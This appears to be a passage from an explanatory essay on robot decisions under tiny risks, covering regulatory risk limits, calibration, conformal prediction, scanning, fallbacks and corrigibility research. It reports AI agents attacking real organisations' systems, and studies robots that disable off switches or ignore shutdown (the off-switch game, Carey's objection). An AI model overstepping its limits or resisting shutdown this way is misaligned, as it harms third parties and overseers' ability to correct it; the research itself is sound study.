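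Splitting a risk into smaller ones is a problem here as well. A robot might treat a one in 10,000 risk of killing someone during a crossing as zero, but a thousand crossings at that risk have a 9.5% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests allowing less risk to an agent that has already taken some. The robot would need to keep a record of its past risks, and a replacement robot would have to inherit that record.

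Rounding small probabilities to zero can also recommend an act that the agent would reject if he knew all the facts, as an example from Barrington shows. Ronnie aims a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and one chamber is loaded. If that chamber is about to fire, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. If a 1% risk of killing is small enough to round to zero, Ronnie should pull the trigger. But if he knew that the chamber was loaded, the constraint against killing would forbid it, and if he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten her.

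Ronnie should therefore pull the trigger only if he doesn't look. Barrington accepts this as a natural result of constraints that allow small risks. But it is a drawback for a robot, because looking first is often the safest thing to do.

### What regulators count

Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, has compiled limits from engineering standards and regulations. They are hard to compare because they count different events over different periods, just as satellite thresholds apply to each conjunction:

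| Field | What the limit counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US airliners | A failure that would normally destroy the aircraft or kill several people, per flight hour | 1 in a billion |
| US space launches | Expected casualties among the public as a whole, per launch | 1 in 10,000 |
| US space launches | Risk to the most endangered member of the public, per launch | 1 in a million |
| US nuclear plants | Damage to the reactor core, per year | 1 in 10,000 |
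| US nuclear plants | Large release of radioactive material, per year | 1 in 100,000 |
| French nuclear plants | Damage to the reactor core, per year | 1 in 100,000 |
| French nuclear plants | Large release of radioactive material, per year | 1 in 10 million |

The aviation limit is 100,000 times lower than the American limit for core damage, but it covers only one type of failure for one hour. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 possible failures of this kind, each exactly at the limit, its chance of such a failure is about three in 10,000 a year, which is higher than the limit for core damage. Risk also accumulates under the nuclear limit. A hundred reactors that each just met the American limit would have a 33% chance of at least one case of core damage in 40 years.

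These limits also differ from the cut-offs that philosophers discuss because they mark how much risk regulators will accept, not the level below which an operator can treat a risk as zero. For dams, according to Zamalloa-Chion, the US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines call for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" even when they are below the guideline. The limits also depend on the harm. American aviation guidance allows a failure that causes passengers physical discomfort to have a probability between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 per flight hour.

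A designer who uses one of these numbers must therefore use it for the same event and period. The European standard for ordinary homes and offices limits the probability of structural failure to about 1.3 in a million per year, or 7 in 100,000 over 50 years. The robot's designers could likewise set a limit for each crossing and for all crossings together. If they accept a one in 1,000 chance that the robot will kill someone during 10,000 crossings, each crossing may carry a risk of about one in 10 million. If they later plan 100,000 crossings with the same total risk, the limit for each falls to about one in 100 million.

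## Acting on near-certainty, or looking, asking and stopping first

Any limit on the chance of disaster also sets a minimum for the chance of success. If the robot should cross only when p is below G/(G + L), it should cross only when its chance of success is above:

1 − G/(G + L) = L/(L + G)

For the crossing this is 250/260, or 96.2%. With a loss of a million against a gain of 10, it is 99.999%.

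### Whether to believe a reported 99.9%

Suppose the robot's software reports a 99.9% chance that the ground will hold. This is well above 96.2%, but it helps only if the software is calibrated, meaning that the ground holds in 99.9% of the cases where the software reports 99.9%. If the ground holds in only 95% of those cases, each crossing has an expected value of −3.

The designers only need to show that the ground holds more than 96.2% of the time after such a report, not the full 99.9%. By the exact bound, this takes 77 trials without a failure at 95% confidence, or about 30,000 if a person is below the slope.

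Neural networks are often most overconfident about inputs unlike any in their training data. Many networks calculate a score z and convert it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the score for "solid ground" is twice the radar reading, and every reading in training was between −2 and 2. A reading of 1 gives a probability of 88%. A reading of 10, which might come from ice or a broken sensor, gives 99.9999998%. In the most common type of network, the score changes at a constant rate as the input moves far enough from the training data, so the reported confidence usually climbs towards 100%.

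Comparing several answers from a model can reveal some of this overconfidence, but it can also produce a false zero. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the same task 20 times with different examples in the prompt. In some scenes the model never chose the right action, so that action's estimated probability was zero.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction treats a reported 99.9% as a score that may or may not match the real frequency. It uses past cases with known answers to find out how low the score of a right answer can be. Ren and colleagues applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. "Place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, and the metal one could start a fire. Their system, KnowNo, has four steps:

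1. A language model suggests four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. People have already marked the right action in n calibration scenes. For each scene, the software subtracts the model's confidence in the right action from 1.
3. The software sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable error rate. Call this number q.
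4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 20 calibration scenes and an acceptable error rate of 15%, the position is 21 × 0.85 = 17.85, which rounds up to 18. If the 18th number is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 20%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 30%, the robot keeps both options and has to ask.

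The guarantee assumes that the new scene comes from the same source as the other 20. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the order, so the chance that it is no higher than the 18th number is at least 18/21, or 85.7%. This is true even if the model's confidences are badly wrong.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted food by a person's tastes and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that keeps the most likely actions until their confidences add up to a chosen total. They adjusted that total so that both methods chose the right plan equally often:

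| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | Adding up confidences | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | Never asking | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of scenes |
| Kitchen, 85% | Adding up confidences | 87% | 75% | 81% of scenes |
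| Kitchen, 85% | Never asking | 62% | 51% | Never |

The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot can carry it out. When Ren and colleagues switched to a language model strongly biased towards the last two options on the list, the plan success rate stayed at 87%, but the robot would have had to ask in 86% of scenes. With a better model, the robot should need to ask less often.

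The guarantee also holds only on average across scenes. A robot could meet an 85% target and still make the wrong choice in every scene with a metal bowl, if such scenes were rare enough. The guarantee depends on the person answering correctly and on new scenes resembling the calibration scenes, so a robot calibrated on dry ground has no guarantee on wet ground.

### The limit with few cases

If the designers want an error rate of 4% from 20 cases, the position in step 3 is 21 × 0.96 = 20.16, which rounds up to 21, but there are only 20 numbers. The robot can then meet the guarantee only by keeping every action, so it would ask every time. The same happens for any error rate below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of cases. For 20 cases, that threshold is about 4.8%.

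This is close to the 4.5% from Laplace's rule, although conformal prediction uses no prior. The break-even probability for the crossing is 1/26, so the designers would need 25 cases for a guarantee at that level. With a person below the slope, they would need about 10,000 cases.

Even 1/(n + 1) is optimistic for designers who have one set of calibration cases, because it averages over all the sets they might have collected. Ren and colleagues used a stricter guarantee that allows for a 1% chance of an unlucky set. The lowest error rate this guarantee can support is 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the chance of an unlucky set. For their 400 scenes, that is 1.1% instead of 0.25%. For 20 cases and a δ of 5%, it is 13.9%, the same as the exact upper bound for 20 clean crossings. Conformal prediction can correct a misleading score, but it can't justify a stronger guarantee from 20 cases than the older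 methods can.

### What a scan is worth

The robot may be able to get more information before it commits itself. Suppose it can scan the ground at a cost of 2. The scanner raises an alarm over 90% of bad ground, which would give way, and 10% of sound ground. The robot takes the detour if there is an alarm and crosses if there isn't. If p is the chance that the ground is bad:

Expected value of scanning = p × 0.1 × (−250) + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 − 34p

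This is higher than the 10 − 260p for crossing at once when p is above 3/226 (1.3%), and higher than the 0 for the detour when p is below 7/34 (20.6%).

| Chance that the ground is bad | Cross at once | Scan first | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 1% | 7.4 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 2.4% (Jeffreys) | 3.8 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 4.5% (Laplace) | −1.8 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 10% | −16 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 25% | −55 | −1.5 | 0 |

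The Jeffreys and Laplace priors led to different decisions about whether to cross, but scanning is the better choice under both. It is also the better choice under worst-case expected value and minimax regret, for both the 0 to 4.8% and 0 to 9.1% intervals. A scan that uses few resources can make it unnecessary to settle which prior is right.

A perfect scan would be worth up to 250p when p is below the break-even point and up to 10(1 − p) when it is above. This limit is highest at the break-even point, where both formulas give 9.6 and a small change in p could change the robot's decision.

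The calculation also shows when the robot should stop scanning. Under Laplace's rule, an alarm raises the chance of bad ground from 4.5% to 30%, which is too high for a second scan to be worthwhile. Under the Jeffreys prior, an alarm raises the chance to 18%, so the robot should scan once more if the scanner's errors are independent. If a scan raises no alarm, the chance is below 1.3% in both cases and the robot should cross.

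A robot that believes p is zero never scans, because it would cross even after an alarm, and the scan would add a loss of 2 without changing its decision. Ignoring every risk below a cut-off can have the same effect. With a person below the slope and a loss of 100,000, scanning is the best choice when p is between about one in 30,000 and one in 1,430. A robot with a cut-off of one in 1,000 would cross without scanning throughout that range.

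Some AI agents have caused harm by acting on a false belief about their surroundings. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. One model reasoned that its planned attack would be unacceptable on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Another continued its attack after recognising that its target was real.

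### Stopping, and when stopping is impossible

Looking and asking take time, so the robot needs a fallback action that keeps the situation acceptably safe in the meantime. A rover can usually stop, but a car on a motorway may have to reach the hard shoulder first, because stopping in its lane could cause a crash. The designers have to test the fallback like any other action and make sure it still works when the main software can't interpret the situation.

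Irreversibility matters so much because driving onto bad ground permanently closes both routes, which stay open if the robot stops at the edge of the crust. If the robot could back out of bad ground with a loss of 20, it would need to be only 67% sure before trying, and it would know more about the crust afterwards.

The threshold also depends on how good the fallback is. So far the alternative to crossing has been worth 0. If it is worth F, the robot should cross when its chance of success is above:

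(L + F)/(L + G)

The threshold for the crossing drops from 96.2% to 57.7% if the fallback is worth −100, and to zero if the fallback is worth −250, because waiting is then as bad as the disaster.

A lander close to the ground is nearly in that position. It can hover only until its fuel runs out, which is how ispace lost its first Moon lander. If it had to be 96.2% certain before touching down, it might never land safely, so it has to take the best site it can still reach.

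Looking may still be worthwhile if it is quick enough. Suppose a lander has a 90% chance of landing safely at its nearest site and an independent 85% chance at the next. A perfect scan of the nearest site would let it switch if that site were bad, raising its chance of a safe landing to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 98.5%. But the scan uses fuel. If r is the chance that the scan makes the lander run out, the lander should scan only if 0.985 × (1 − r) is above 0.9, which means r must be below about 8.6%.

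### The off-switch game

A person's decision to stop a robot can also give the robot information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is meant to do what is best for a person but may be uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

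Suppose the robot knows the crust will hold but doesn't know whether its owners mind wheel tracks. The crossing is worth 10 if they don't mind and −50 if they do.

| Robot's confidence that the owners don't mind | Cross at once | Wait for an owner who is always right | Owner's error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |
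| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the robot is 90% sure that its owners will approve, waiting for their decision is worth 9 on average, because it gains 10 when they approve and loses nothing when they don't. If it is 100% sure, it gains nothing by waiting rather than acting immediately, and even a small chance of a mistaken shutdown is a reason to bypass the off switch. The robot therefore benefits from correction only while it is unsure of its goal or of some fact that its owners know.

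Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They compare this with the rule that free information never has a negative expected value. When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve and the person sometimes errs:

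Advantage of waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief. The responsiveness r is how much the chance of permission rises, on average, for each extra unit of value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive when the robot is more uncertain about the action, and less so when the person's decisions are unreliable.

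A robot should not always defer to a human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child a large off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose a useful action to propose.

Another important limit of the model, which its authors acknowledge, is the assumption that the person is the robot's only source of information about its goal. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

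### Carey's objection

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants from that person's behaviour. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the argument for deference fails if the robot is uncertain about the wrong things.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the person knows. A safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever the person says. It therefore causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other games yield at most 2 each, so the average is negative.

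Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot calculates a value of 54 for continuing and 0 for shutting down, so it ignores the command. It is uncertain about the person's preference, but it assigns zero probability to its own formula being wrong, and no shutdown command can change that.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- Forcing the robot to obey shutdown commands raises the average to 0.9. The person asks for the safe action and shuts down any robot that disobeys.
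- If the faulty robot can avoid the place where the command works, it will, and the average becomes negative again.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too, so nobody gains anything.
- Giving the robot as much for shutting down as it expects from continuing works if avoiding the switch costs it something. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

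Carey concludes that designers should build a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the software contains serious errors. The robot must also have no reason to remove it. This is a strong objection to using uncertainty as the main safeguard, because designers need the switch most when they have made a mistake they don't know about. It doesn't undermine the mathematics of the off-switch game, which assumes that the robot's prior is right.

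Researchers have also disagreed about whether obedience is always desirable. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that some regard ignoring a mistaken shutdown command as a feature, while Carey regards it as a bug. A mistaken shutdown usually does little harm to a robot near a cliff, which favours obedience, but it could destroy a lander whose engines are firing.

*Human Control* (2023), which Carey co-wrote, narrows the conditions further. It proves that an agent of this kind will shut down on request if, among other conditions, the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and the agent knows what the person has observed.

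*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a person and an assistant each know something the other doesn't, their best joint policy can have the assistant act without waiting for the person's decision, even if the person is fully rational. In one example, the assistant obtains code to delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to switch it off when the system is old, because code for the new system would cause a crash. But this also blocks code that would have worked on the old system.

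*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the original result applies only to an agent that already tries to serve the person's interests, which nobody yet knows how to ensure.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI agents usually treat their goals as settled, so the argument from uncertainty seldom applies to them. It acknowledges the competing view that rewarding deference in training could produce agents that reliably accept correction.

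### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that leaves unprecedented actions to someone else. It has a mentor, who may be a human or a program already known to be safe, and it chooses between acting and deferring at every step:

1. The agent gives a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these with Bayes' rule.
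2. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
3. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If this is better than its own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead. The mentor also acts if the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

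A sufficiently pessimistic agent is guaranteed, with high probability, never to be the first to cause any event that has never happened, as long as the event isn't too hard to recognise. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know that it is possible.

The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before then, both models fit the evidence equally well, so Bayes' rule never lowers the second's probability relative to the first. If β is high enough, the second model stays on the agent's list and assigns zero value to any plan that would immediately cause the event. The agent then chooses another plan or defers.

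A robot that used observed frequencies as probabilities could ignore a disaster that had never happened. Cohen and Hutter's agent treats the lack of a precedent as a reason to leave the action to the mentor.

The chance that the guarantee fails is at most:

(1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model, and c is the probability of that model's pessimistic version divided by the probability of the true model. Suppose w is 1% and c is one in 1,000. To keep the chance of failure at or below 1%, β has to be at least 99.99999%. If observing the mentor first had raised w to 50%, a β of 99.9995% would be enough. The guarantee requires both w and c to be above zero, so it depends on the agent obeying Cromwell's rule for the true model and its pessimistic version.

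Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero. They can't say how long this takes. In general environments, no learner can have a guaranteed limit on its total losses, because a single wrong step may trap it permanently. The calculations are also far too large for a computer unless the set of models is very simple.

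Setting β is a harder problem for designers. In a 2020 forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to trust. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah comments there that such an agent might always defer. The guarantee covers harmless new events as well as disasters, so a very pessimistic robot might defer to its mentor rather than try even a harmless new route.

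The guarantee also depends on the mentor's judgement. If the mentor crosses wet crust safely, even by luck, the agent has a precedent for doing the same. If the crust gives way under the mentor, the catastrophe has happened anyway. The agent avoids going first, but someone still has to decide whether the first wet crossing is worth the risk.
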